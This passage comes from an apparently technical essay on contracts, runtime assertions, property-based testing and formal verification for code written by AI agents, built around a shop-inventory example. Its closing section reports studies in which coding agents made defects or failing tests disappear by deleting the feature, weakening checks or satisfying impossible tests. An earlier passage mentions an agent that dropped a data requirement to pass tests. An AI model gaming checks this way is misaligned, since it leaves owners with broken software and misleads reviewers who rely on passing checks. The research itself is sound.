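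An operation that has to change two fields usually changes one first, so the invariant can be false in between, as it is in `withdraw` after the money is deducted but before the withdrawal is added to the history. Checking only at entry and exit allows for this, unless the operation calls other code halfway through. Suppose `withdraw` sends the customer a notification between its two changes, and the notification code calls the account's statement function. The invariant check on entry to that function fails. This failure is useful, because the statement would have shown inconsistent figures. A failure in a private helper that `withdraw` calls to finish the job would be a nuisance, so Eiffel checks the invariant around calls from other objects and skips the check when an object calls its own routines.

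Threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, cause worse problems. With 7 of 10 units reserved, thread A handles a request for 2 units and saves 7 as the old value. Thread B then reserves 1 unit, making the total 8, before A adds its 2, making it 10. Both reservations are correct, but A's postcondition fails because it requires a total of 7 + 2 = 9.

The checks can also miss a real fault. Suppose two threads are each reserving 2 units, and both read 7 and write 9. The shop has now promised 11 units but recorded only 9. Each postcondition still holds, because 7 + 2 = 9, and so does the invariant, because 9 is less than 10.

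The usual solution is a lock that one thread holds from the first check to the last, so that nothing else can change the record. Other threads have to wait, and slower checks make them wait longer. If the shop runs on several servers, a lock inside one program isn't enough, and the database has to prevent the overlap.

### What happens when a clause is false

Languages differ in how they handle a failed contract. Eiffel raises an exception, and Meyer allows the routine either to fix the problem and try again or to restore the invariant and report failure to the caller. According to the D Language Foundation's *Contract Programming*, a D program whose contract is false is in an undefined state, which leaves little basis for trying again. The same page gives better compiled code as one reason to build contracts into a language, because the compiler can use information from them. If a contract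 goes unchecked, however, the compiler may rely on something false.

C++26, the forthcoming version of C++, leaves the response open. Neațu, Alexandrescu and colleagues (2026), in *RO 2-056 6.11.2 [basic.contract.eval] Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable*, summarise its four evaluation modes. The handler in the table is a function that runs after a violation, for example to write it to a log:

| Mode | Evaluates the clause? | Calls the handler? | If the clause is false |
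|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | The program continues |
| Observe | Yes | Yes | The program continues |
| Enforce | Yes | Yes | The program stops, unless the handler throws an exception |
| Quick-enforce | Yes | No | The program stops at once |

The C++ site wrocpp recommends observe mode for adding contracts to existing code, because it logs violations and a mistaken clause can't crash the program. That would also be a sensible way to try out clauses a model has written.

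The compiler and its settings normally determine the mode, rather than the contract itself. Neațu and colleagues object that nobody can tell such a contract from a comment without auditing the build settings. Programmers who need certainty write the condition twice, once as a contract and once as an ordinary `if`, and the two can stop matching as the code changes. Python has the same weakness, because running it with the `-O` option removes every `assert`.

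The objection has had some effect. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that C++26 failed its first international approval ballot, mainly because of contracts. In November 2026 the committee kept contracts but added a label that forces the program to check a particular clause whatever the build settings. It approved the revised standard by 111 votes to 9, and a second ballot is due. A team could put that label on `reserved ≤ total` and leave the less important clauses configurable.

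C++26 still can't express the shop's whole contract directly. Escher Technologies (2025), which makes verification tools, points out that C++26 postconditions can't refer to old values and that the language has no way to declare what a function may modify. A programmer would have to save the old number of reserved units by hand and compare it with the new number in the function body.

A clause must also not change anything. C++26 compilers may evaluate a clause several times, or skip it if they can work out the result, so a clause that adds 1 to a counter starting at 0 could leave it at 0, 1 or 17.

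### What the checks cost

Comparing two numbers costs almost nothing, but some invariants cover a whole collection. `withdraw` takes roughly the same time however long the account's history is, because it changes one number and adds one entry. Checking that the balance equals the sum of the history means reading every entry. Over the first n withdrawals, the exit checks alone read

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

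entries. For 100,000 withdrawals, that is about 5 billion. At 100 million entries a second, the checks would take 50 seconds, while the withdrawals themselves would take a fraction of a second. Checking on entry as well would double this.

Preconditions can be just as slow to check. A binary search finds a value in a sorted list of a million entries in about 20 comparisons, but confirming that the list is sorted takes 999,999.

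A faster check can often catch nearly the same errors. If the balance matched the history before a withdrawal, it will still match afterwards as long as the balance changed by exactly the amount of the new entry and the older entries stayed the same. Comparing the change in balance with the new entry takes constant time. This comparison won't detect that other code has altered an old entry, so the shop could also run the full sum every night. Alternatively, it could run the slow checks only in tests and leave the fast ones on for customers.

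### Only the cases that run

A program can contain every clause of the contract and still oversell if nobody tries the right request. The faulty `reserve_bulk` oversells exactly when

largest lot ≤ free stock < sum of the lots

With 3 units free and two lots, this is how many of the shop's 10 units end up reserved:

| First lot | Second lot: 1 | Second lot: 2 | Second lot: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | **11** |
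| 2 | 10 | **11** | **12** |
| 3 | **11** | **12** | **13** |

The six bold cases break the invariant. The function correctly rejects any request with a lot of 4 or more, and a request with only one lot never exposes the fault.

Property-based testing looks for such cases automatically. A programmer states a property that must always hold and describes the permitted inputs, and a tool generates inputs at random. QuickCheck introduced the approach for the language Haskell in 2000, and Hypothesis is a widely used version for Python. With the wrapper above, a Hypothesis test takes only a few lines:

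```
@given(st.lists(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=10), min_size=1))
def test_reserve_bulk(lots):
    item = Item(total=10, reserved=7)
    checked_reserve_bulk(item, lots)
```

The test contains no expected answers because the contract checks every result. When the tool finds a failure, it tries to simplify the input to make the mistake easier to see. For example, a failing request for lots of 3, 1, 2 and 3 might shrink to 1 and 3.

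If a share p of inputs breaks a clause, N independent random tests find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.001, that is 10% with 100 tests and 63% with 1,000. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

How the tool chooses inputs can matter more than how many tests it runs. If it picks two lots uniformly between 1 and 10, the six bad pairs are 6% of the possible pairs, and 100 tests find the fault 99.8% of the time. If it picks them between 1 and 100, the same six pairs are only 0.06% of the possible pairs, so 100 tests find the fault 6% of the time and 1,000 tests find it 45% of the time. Real tools improve the odds by favouring small and boundary values. A solver can also construct rare inputs directly, and Lim and colleagues used one to break preconditions.

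Some faults arise from a sequence of operations rather than one unusual request. A test of the shop could reserve units, cancel reservations and mark units as damaged in random order, checking the invariant after each step. It would soon reach the state in which 9 units are reserved and 2 are damaged, even if the person who wrote the test had never thought of it.

Agents can run these tools too, and *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes agents using them to find bugs across Python packages. But somebody still has to choose a useful property. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models often wrote properties that were either trivial, such as a result having the right type, or false for correct code.

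### A failed assertion as feedback

An ordinary test of the request for 2 and 2 would tell the agent that it expected False and got True. A failed contract check can tell it more:

```
invariant broken on exit from reserve_bulk
    reserved <= total       reserved = 11, total = 10
    lots = [2, 2]           reserved = 7 on entry
```

Python includes such details only if somebody puts them in the message. The wrapper above would report just "invariant on exit".

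The two kinds of feedback also differ in where the expected answer comes from. Somebody had to work out that the shop should refuse 2 and 2, but the contract applies to requests whose answers nobody has worked out. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), recommends recording separately who proposes an input, who determines the expected output, and what validates it. When a model supplies the expected answer itself, agreement among several attempts gives only limited reassurance, because they may share a misconception.

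*Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) builds a repair loop in which one agent writes code and another tests it against properties derived from the task, then reports the simplest failing input. For a program that splits a number into prime factors, the report might be that the program's factors for 4 multiply to 2. The coding agent can see that this is wrong without being given the correct factors.

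The clearest measurement of what such feedback needs to contain comes from a task other than programming. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model answered questions about which actions a machine must take under a set of requirements. A solver rejected wrong answers, and the model could try again. Only the feedback varied:

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
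|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| Those requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

Naming the broken rule helped a great deal, and adding a concrete case helped further. The gains may not be the same size for code, where a counterexample can be far from the line that needs fixing. Sending an agent both the violated clause and the smallest failing input still makes sense, since property-based testing produces both.

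### Assertions that models place inside code

Checks at the end of a function can fail a long way from the mistake. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) studies assertions placed between the steps of a program. In one example, code that merges overlapping intervals should sort them by starting point but sorts them by end point. Given 10–20 and 1–100, it leaves them in that order and returns 10–100 when the right answer is 1–100. An end-to-end test shows only that the answer is wrong, but an assertion after the sort, requiring the starting points to be in order, fails right next to the faulty line.

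Models were poor at writing such assertions without training. Le-Anh and colleagues gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder correct solutions to programming-contest problems and asked them to add assertions. They measured how often the assertions held when the correct programs ran, and what share of relevant mutants they rejected. They then trained the models on assertions that had held in every run of a correct program and rejected at least 90% of the mutants that could affect them:

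| Model size | Hold on correct code, before training | After | Reject mutants, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 28% | 44% | 17% | 78% |
| 14 billion | 52% | 65% | 20% | 77% |
| 32 billion | 63% | 81% | 26% | 68% |

Training made the assertions far more sensitive to faults, but even the largest trained model's assertions failed about a fifth of the time on correct code. An agent that acts on such a false alarm may break working code.

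The benefit for repair was small. With feedback about violated assertions, the trained models fixed 14.0%, 24.1% and 28.3% of human-written bugs on the first attempt, from the smallest model to the largest. The untrained models, without that feedback, fixed 8.9%, 23.7% and 26.1%. Both the model and the feedback changed, so the comparison can't show how much the assertions contributed. All three models are far behind current ones, which may write better assertions without special training.

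### Tests written from a contract

An agent can also write a contract first and use it to decide what to test. Tufano, McClure and colleagues tried this in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) on 90 past bugs from Google's production code. They gave agents running Gemini 3 Flash the repaired version of a file with its tests removed, and told them nothing about the bug. An ordinary agent wrote tests straight away, while a second agent first wrote down each function's preconditions and postconditions in English, along with tests that would check them. A bug counted as detected if an agent's tests passed on the repaired code and failed on the original buggy code.

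| Attempts per bug | Detected, ordinary agent | Detected, contract first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 41.1% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 49.4% | 56.6% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 53.4% | 63.2% | 0.04 |

Over five attempts, the contract-first agent found 12 bugs that the ordinary one missed, and missed 3 that the ordinary one found. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The evidence of a benefit is moderate, because the researchers made five such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons.

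Writing the contracts raised the token count by 38%, but the extra tokens may be worthwhile. Three contract-first attempts detected slightly more bugs than five ordinary ones, and they use fewer tokens in total if attempts of the same kind use about the same number.

The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of runs when the written contract covered the behaviour behind it, compared with 19.4% when it didn't. Some of that gap may exist because an obvious bug is easier both to describe and to test. In 110 runs, the agent wrote down the right condition but its tests still missed the bug, most often (in 37 runs) because the test inputs were too simple. Property-based testing might help with those 37, though Tufano and colleagues didn't try it.

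The agents in this experiment derived their contracts from code that was already correct. An agent testing a function it has just written can't assume the code is correct, so the results are better evidence that contracts can protect working code from later edits than that they can find faults in new code.

### Having checks and having enough of them

In 2006, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball found that files with a higher density of assertions had fewer faults in two Microsoft components. In 2015, Casalnuovo and colleagues found that functions with assertions had fewer defects in C and C++ projects on GitHub. Both results are correlations, and careful programmers may both write more assertions and make fewer mistakes. Polikarpova's experiment with Eiffel is better evidence that the checks themselves matter, because stronger contracts exposed more than twice as many faults in the same code.

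*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) found that counting the checks in agent programs reveals little about what those checks cover. The study examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems, including coding agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI, call a language model and act on its reply. A model's reply can vary from run to run, so the surrounding program has to check whatever it relies on.

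To find missing checks, the researchers needed a standard that didn't come from the code. One AI agent described what each call was for, and another derived the necessary constraints from that description without seeing the code. A third extracted the constraints the program enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every stage, in full or on a sample.

The programs checked something in code both before and after the call at 82% of the sites, but only 5.3% of sites satisfied their whole expected contract. The median site satisfied a third of it. Programs met 37% of all the expected constraints, which is a better guide to how much they enforce than the 5.3%, because a single missing constraint makes a site fail the whole contract. If each constraint were met 37% of the time, a site with four independent constraints would meet them all only about 2% of the time.

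Many of the checks tested the form of a reply, not its meaning. STORM, a research assistant, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or begin with "No". The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with a capitalised "No", so it approves the topic if the reply starts with a lower-case "no" or if the model refuses to answer. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check in which a model judges whether a proposed action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action.

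Most of the 1,697 gaps were less serious than that. Further analysis found that 290 were technically exploitable, and that adding the missing constraint would block or narrow an attack for 114 of them. These resulted from 60 underlying faults, of which the researchers triggered 38. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and blocked every variant they knew of in 23. Many of the other 15 required either a judgment about meaning, which is beyond a simple check, or stronger isolation than a patch could add.

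## Proving that an edit keeps the contract

A runtime check catches the faulty `reserve_bulk` only if a request exposes the fault. Without running the function, a verifier combines the code and the contract into a logical formula and tries to prove that the formula is true for all values of its variables. If the proof succeeds, no permitted request can break the contract.

### From code to a formula

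The usual method works backwards. The weakest precondition of a piece of code C for a condition Q, written wp(C, Q), is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees C will finish with Q true. For an assignment, it comes from the same substitution as in Hoare's rule. The line in `reserve` that records a reservation gives

wp(reserved := reserved + quantity, reserved ≤ total) = (reserved + quantity ≤ total)

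A branch needs a condition for each path:

wp(if B then S else T, Q) = (B ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(T, Q))

In `reserve`, B is the test quantity > total − reserved. If it is true, the function returns False and changes nothing, so the invariant must already hold. If it is false, the assignment runs. The weakest precondition of the whole function for the invariant is therefore

(quantity > total − reserved ⇒ reserved ≤ total) ∧ (quantity ≤ total − reserved ⇒ reserved + quantity ≤ total)

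The verifier has to prove this from the contract's assumptions that the quantity is positive and that reserved ≤ total on entry. The first half follows from the invariant on entry, and the second half is one inequality written in two ways.

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus pass the formula to an SMT solver, the kind of tool that Lim and colleagues used to construct forbidden inputs. Here the solver looks for values that make the formula false, and the proof is complete if it establishes that there are none. For the faulty `reserve_bulk` with two lots, a and b, the formula includes

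a ≤ total − reserved ∧ b ≤ total − reserved ⇒ reserved + a + b ≤ total

The solver can refute this with total = 1, reserved = 0 and two lots of 1, where the shop has promised two units but owns one. Sometimes a solver stops without an answer, and the verifier then rejects the function even if it is correct.

### What a loop needs

Working backwards breaks down at a loop, because the verifier can't tell in advance how many passes the loop will make. This one adds up the lots in a bulk request:

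```
wanted = 0
i = 0
while i < len(lots):
    wanted += lots[i]
    i += 1
```

Somebody has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Here it is that 0 ≤ i ≤ len(lots) and that `wanted` equals the sum of the first i lots. The verifier then has three things to prove, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, call establishment, preservation and exit:

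- Establishment: the invariant holds before the loop starts. Both variables are 0, and the sum of no lots is 0.
- Preservation: if the invariant holds and i < len(lots), it still holds after one more pass. Adding `lots[i]` to the sum of the first i lots gives the sum of the first i + 1.
- Exit: when the loop stops, the invariant gives the result the rest of the function needs. The loop stops when i ≥ len(lots), and the invariant says i ≤ len(lots), so i equals len(lots) and `wanted` is the sum of them all.

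The exit step fails without the clause about i, even though that clause looks too obvious to write down. The verifier also needs proof that the loop ends, which Hoare's division program lacked. This loop ends because len(lots) − i falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below zero.

If the author omits the invariant, the verifier can assume almost nothing about `wanted` after the loop, so it rejects correct code. Such proof hints require knowledge of logic that most developers lack, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), and they can be long. The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct, have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

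A failed proof can also reveal a missing precondition. Li and colleagues describe a C function that counts the elements of a list, with a contract that requires it to return the list's length. The proof succeeded for the three loop obligations but failed at the line that adds 1 to the count. A C integer has a maximum value, and the contract allowed lists longer than that. They had to add a precondition that limits the length.

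### One function at a time

When one function calls another, the verifier checks that the caller meets the other function's precondition and then assumes its postcondition. It doesn't look at the other function's body. The frame condition determines which facts the caller can still rely on after the call.

So if an agent rewrites the body of `reserve` and the contract stands, only `reserve` needs a new proof. Other edits reach further:

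| What the agent changed | What needs proving again |
|---|---|
| The body of a function | That function |
| A contract, by weakening the precondition or strengthening the postcondition | That function |
| A contract, in any other way | That function and everything that calls it |
| An invariant on shared data | Every function that changes the data or relies on the invariant |

The shop's invariant changed when staff asked to mark units as damaged, from reserved ≤ total to reserved + damaged ≤ total. The verifier now has to show for `reserve` that

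quantity ≤ total − reserved ⇒ reserved + damaged + quantity ≤ total

This is false. With 10 units in total, 7 reserved, 2 damaged and a request for 3, the left side is true but the right side becomes 12 ≤ 10. The agent gets this failure even if it never opened the file that contains `reserve`, which matters because agents often miss code that depends on what they changed.

Proving functions separately works only if their contracts guarantee enough for proofs about their callers. In another example from Li and colleagues, the contract of a function that adds an element to a list guaranteed only that some list exists afterwards. This was true and easy to prove, but a program that added two elements and then computed the length could not be proved, because nothing ruled out a list too long to count. Li and colleagues strengthened the postcondition to guarantee that the result is the new element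 followed by the old list.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof covers the six bad pairs in 10,000 that random tests of the shop usually missed, but it depends on the verifier's unproved assumptions. Kleppmann notes that a proof checker is a small program that has itself been verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get through. That describes proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq better than Dafny or Verus, which rely on a large solver. Li and colleagues, who used Rocq, still had to trust its core, as well as a mathematical description of how C behaves and the program that translates C source into that description. They also list the assumptions they made about functions outside the proof.

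For the shop, the biggest such assumption would probably be about the database. If the contract says that the database stores every update but the real database loses some, the proof is still valid but the stock count is wrong. A simplified model of the machine causes a similar problem. A verifier that treated integers as unlimited would have approved the list-counting function without the extra precondition. The formula for `reserve` also assumes that nothing else changes the stock between the test and the assignment, so it doesn't protect the shop against two customers ordering at the same moment.

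### Writing code for a given contract

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) provided the first large measurement of whether models can write code together with its proof. In September 2025, they gave nine models formal contracts without English descriptions. For most tasks, the models had five attempts, and they saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

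| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The usually quoted figures are in the last column, which pools all nine models. A team with only one of those models would have done noticeably worse. The models wrote the code easily but had difficulty proving it correct. The tasks were also small, typically solvable in under 100 lines.

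The gaps between the languages have several causes. Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to a solver, whereas in Lean the model has to choose the proof steps. Verus code also has to handle the limits of Rust's integers. Many tasks were machine translations of each other. In a hand-checked sample of solved tasks, about 9% of the contracts were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

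*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 250 competition problems, each with an English description and a Dafny contract. The agent writes a solution, runs the verifier, and uses the errors to try again, up to 20 times. It also keeps notes on what it learned from earlier attempts, and the software around it rejects any attempt that removes a clause of the contract. The agent produced verified code for 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 in one attempt. The agent solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

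Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs into Python and ran the competition's own tests on them. Of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems, only 32 passed. Another 39 took too long and 4 ran out of memory. On the medium problems, 6 of 52 passed. None of the failures was a wrong answer. The contracts didn't cover speed, and a slow, simple program is often easier to prove correct. Some of the slowness also came from the translation into Python.

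### Proving code that already exists

Adding proof hints to finished code is easier than writing a verified program from scratch. DafnyBench tests this with 782 verified programs stripped of their assertions and loop invariants. Claude Opus 3 restored enough hints to verify 68% of them in June 2024, and Bursuc and colleagues measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 just over a year later. For 96% of the programs, at least one of the models they tested succeeded.

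In June 2026, Breen and colleagues' agent reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 68.5% in a single attempt. Most of the improvement came within the first five rounds of feedback. The benchmark therefore has little room left to distinguish good models from better ones. Part of the benchmark comes from public code on GitHub, so models may have seen some of the missing hints in training.

Projects in the autumn of 2026 extended this to whole libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Their agents worked on the unmodified machine code, so the result doesn't depend on a compiler being correct. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which Lean checked. People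 still have to trust about 26,000 lines, roughly three times the length of the seL4 kernel, that state the properties and describe the processor.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers more software but proves less about it. With the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that the programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system. A shop program that sells 11 units from a stock of 10 doesn't crash, so a proof like this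 would miss the error unless somebody had written the invariant as an assertion.

Li and colleagues proved memory safety for 259 C functions, including parts of an industrial cryptography library. They proved for only two of their seven cases that the code also computes the right result. A person still had to judge whether the contracts matched the requirements, which took ten minutes to eight hours per case. In one case, that review exposed a bug that read past the end of a block of memory.

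In the work on larger systems, people still write most of the contracts. According to wal.sh's *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, notes on a talk by Shan Lu, frontier models can write Verus proofs for systems code at repository scale, but against fixed specifications that people wrote.

### Editing code that already has a proof

An agent that maintains verified software has to change working code, repair the proofs that the change breaks, and leave the contracts alone unless the task is to change them. No published benchmark seems to measure how often agents succeed at this. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) includes proof repair among the topics that designers of such languages should consider.

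A few individual cases are encouraging. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that Aristotle, an agent from Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. The refactoring agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment had no such guarantee of equivalence.

*Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) suggests that proofs could even speed up this kind of work. Its example is lean-zip, a data-compression program written in Lean, with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. An agent could try aggressive optimisations, and Lean would reject any that lose data. The theorem doesn't cover size, though, so a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it.

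Lorica contrasts this with a coding agent that sped up a database sixfold by dropping the requirement to keep the data, but passed the tests. A proof would have stopped the agent only if someone had written that requirement into the contract.

### From intent to receipt in PDD Kit

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype, built with Microsoft Research and published in November 2026, for teams whose members don't know formal methods. It runs inside Chopin, a shared planning tool, and works like this:

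1. The team states its intent in plain language, for example that only admin accounts get admin tokens. A token here is the proof of identity that a program hands out at login.
2. A planning agent reads the code and asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask. It records the answers in a document called the intent artifact, together with a boundary around the parts that the team will take on trust. Two reviewers must approve it.
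3. The tool turns whatever it can formalise into Verus contracts, with `requires` for preconditions and `ensures` for postconditions.
4. Verus checks a proof that the coding agent's program meets those contracts for every input. Tests check the rest, and another model looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent. If the clauses contradict each other, the team has to decide what it wants.
5. The pull request, the proposed change that the team will merge, contains the proved code and a receipt. Every result is labelled with the kind of evidence behind it, a proof or tests.

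Tests have to cover anything the proof can't, such as a third-party cryptography library. Without the receipt, a reviewer could assume that a green tick on the login code also covers the encryption it uses.

*Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026) describes a trial on Pet Store, a demonstration shop in Rust. The article is Le Fil IA's machine-written summary of a Microsoft Research post. The team verified the login logic, and Verus exposed existing bugs. The developer reviewed the intent but did not read the generated code line by line. This evidence comes from one part of one demonstration program. GitHub Next's chart of where reviewers' time would go is illustrative and not based on measurements.

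Translating English into Verus is probably the weakest step. "Only admin accounts get admin tokens" might become a clause saying that if the function returns an admin token, the account is an admin account. A login function can satisfy this clause even if it never issues admin tokens, or if its tokens keep working after the account loses admin status. Reviewers who approve the English sentence may assume it rules out both behaviors.

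GitHub Next warns that models left to write their own specifications tend to choose ones that rule out almost nothing. Its model-run gap review should catch some of these weak specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of model-written Verus contracts in which the models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures, so a person who can read the clauses would still be useful.

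### Proofs about a model of the code

The shop's program is in Python, which Dafny, Verus and Lean don't read. A team can still have an agent describe the code in a formal language and then check the description. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, did this in autumn 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5 and the company's toolkit for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus recount that the model formalised the code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state can change. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations).

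*Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) shows what each tool contributes in a small inventory program. One item is in stock, and two callers try to reserve it. Each caller checks that the stock is positive and then subtracts 1. If both check before either subtracts, the stock ends at −1. This happens in four of the six possible orders of the checks and subtractions.

| Method | What it can cover | What it misses |
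|---|---|---|
| TLA+ model | Every order of steps, for a small number of callers and items | Whether the Java code follows the model |
| Lean proof | The arithmetic, for every possible stock level | The second caller, unless the proof includes one |
| Java tests | The real code | Inputs and timings that nobody tried |

Eisele had a coding agent write the code, the model and the proof, and notes that one misunderstanding could appear in all three.

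The main objection to this method is that it proves properties of a formal model of the code, not of the code itself. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, accept that the bugs found this way are real. But a language model's translation of a program is only its interpretation. The translation may omit an error path, for instance, and every proof will still succeed. Crichton (2026) makes a similar point in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* about Raft, a method that lets several servers agree on the same data. TLA+ can check a model of Raft, but not whether a Rust implementation is correct.

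Such mistakes are common. In SysMoBench, a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ description of the Raft code in etcd, a widely used data store. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which had little to do with etcd's code. In another case, the description kept old votes that the real program overwrites. Across frontier models, the descriptions were almost always valid TLA+ but scored only about 46% on agreement with the code.

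An inaccurate model does much less harm when the aim is to find bugs. If the checker reports that two lots of 2 oversell the stock, the agent can test this by sending that request to the real program. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a set of instructions that packages Cherny's method for several coding agents, has the agent trace each counterexample to lines of source code, try to reproduce the bug, and then fix it. A false alarm wastes some time. There is no equivalent test for a report that the model has no bugs.

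Teams can also search for bugs without formal modelling. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find code that breaks its own implicit rules, and the simplest methods worked best. A team that only wants a list of bugs may not find more of them by using a more elaborate method.

A team that wants assurance needs a reliable link between the model and the code. The best kind is a mechanical translation with fixed rules, like the one Li and colleagues used for C. If a rule is wrong, correcting it fixes every translation that used it. Tolmach and Klaus also suggest a check that takes less effort: run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. The shop could do this with thousands of random bulk requests. It would have to repeat the comparison after every edit, because a proof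 about the model stays valid no matter how much the Python code changes.

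## Passing the checks without keeping the contract

Suppose the shop's contract check fails on the request for lots of 2 and 2. The agent can fix the bug by adding up the lots before comparing the total with the free stock. It can also make the failure disappear by deleting the assertion, weakening the invariant, or removing bulk reservations. Only the first change gives the owner what they asked for.

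Tests, runtime checks and proofs all compare the code with some statement of what it should do, and an agent that can edit the code can often edit that statement too.

### Removing the feature along with the fault

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project rule that the code alone doesn't reveal, such as which layer may import from which, or that every new command needs a test. Claude Code worked on each pull request five times with each of three models, under three conditions:

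- Alone: the agent had to review the pull request against the project's conventions and fix any problems.
- With findings: a commercial checker, CodeAssure, gave the agent the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. The checker also objected if the agent removed a file that the pull request had added. The agent got a second pass if problems remained.
- With findings but no deletion check: the checker no longer objected to removed files.

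The table counts a run as repaired only if the defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. "Feature removed" means that the defects were gone because the agent had deleted or emptied a new file, or undone the change the pull request was making. Each row covers 125 runs:

| Model | Condition | Repaired | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | Alone | 26% | 10% |
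| | Findings | 69% | 6% |
| | Findings, no deletion check | 54% | 15% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | Alone | 46% | 25% |
| | Findings | 90% | 2% |
| | Findings, no deletion check | 70% | 23% |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | Alone | 45% | 35% |
| | Findings | 93% | 0% |
| | Findings, no deletion check | 85% | 14% |

The largest model, working alone, removed the feature most often. It would have scored 80% instead of 45% on a benchmark that checked only whether the defect was gone.

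The agents had arguably followed the prompt. They were told to fix any problems the pull request introduced, and deleting the offending file does that. But the prompt called only for a review against the project's conventions and structure, so the agents had to infer that the feature should survive, and often had to work out the rules too. The project's rule files were read-only throughout, so locking the contract does not prevent this kind of failure.

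The study's best evidence concerns the deletion check, because nothing else changed when Wynter turned it off. The number of runs with removals rose from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. The check increased the cost of a change by 13% to 42%, mainly because agents needed the second pass more often. Its 8-point effect on Fable's repair rate could be due to chance.

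The gain from the findings themselves, 43 to 48 points, is harder to interpret. Agents that received findings also had different instructions and could make a second attempt. CodeAssure had been set up with each project's rules, including the kinds that the planted defects broke. Together, nine free analysis tools without that setup detected only 8 of the 31 defects, so somebody has to write the rules down before any tool can check them. Wynter also works for the company that sells CodeAssure, a conflict of interest declared in the paper.

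The deletion check detects only missing or empty files. Across the study, 21 Python repairs kept the file but removed the behaviour the pull request had added.

A checker's findings can also narrow an agent's search. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one of them to the agent. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it had repaired all four calls every time.

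Five more pull requests contained no defects, but agents working alone still edited the code in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Fable deleted the correct feature in another 5 of its 25 runs. When the checker reported nothing, no agent edited the code.

### Tests that contradict the task

Wynter's agents had no tests to satisfy. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what agents do when a test conflicts with the task. It alters the tests of existing benchmarks so that no correct program can pass them. In the shop, this would be like telling the agent to refuse requests that exceed the stock and then supplying a test that expects requests for 2 and 2 to both succeed. An agent can pass only by breaking its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it does so.

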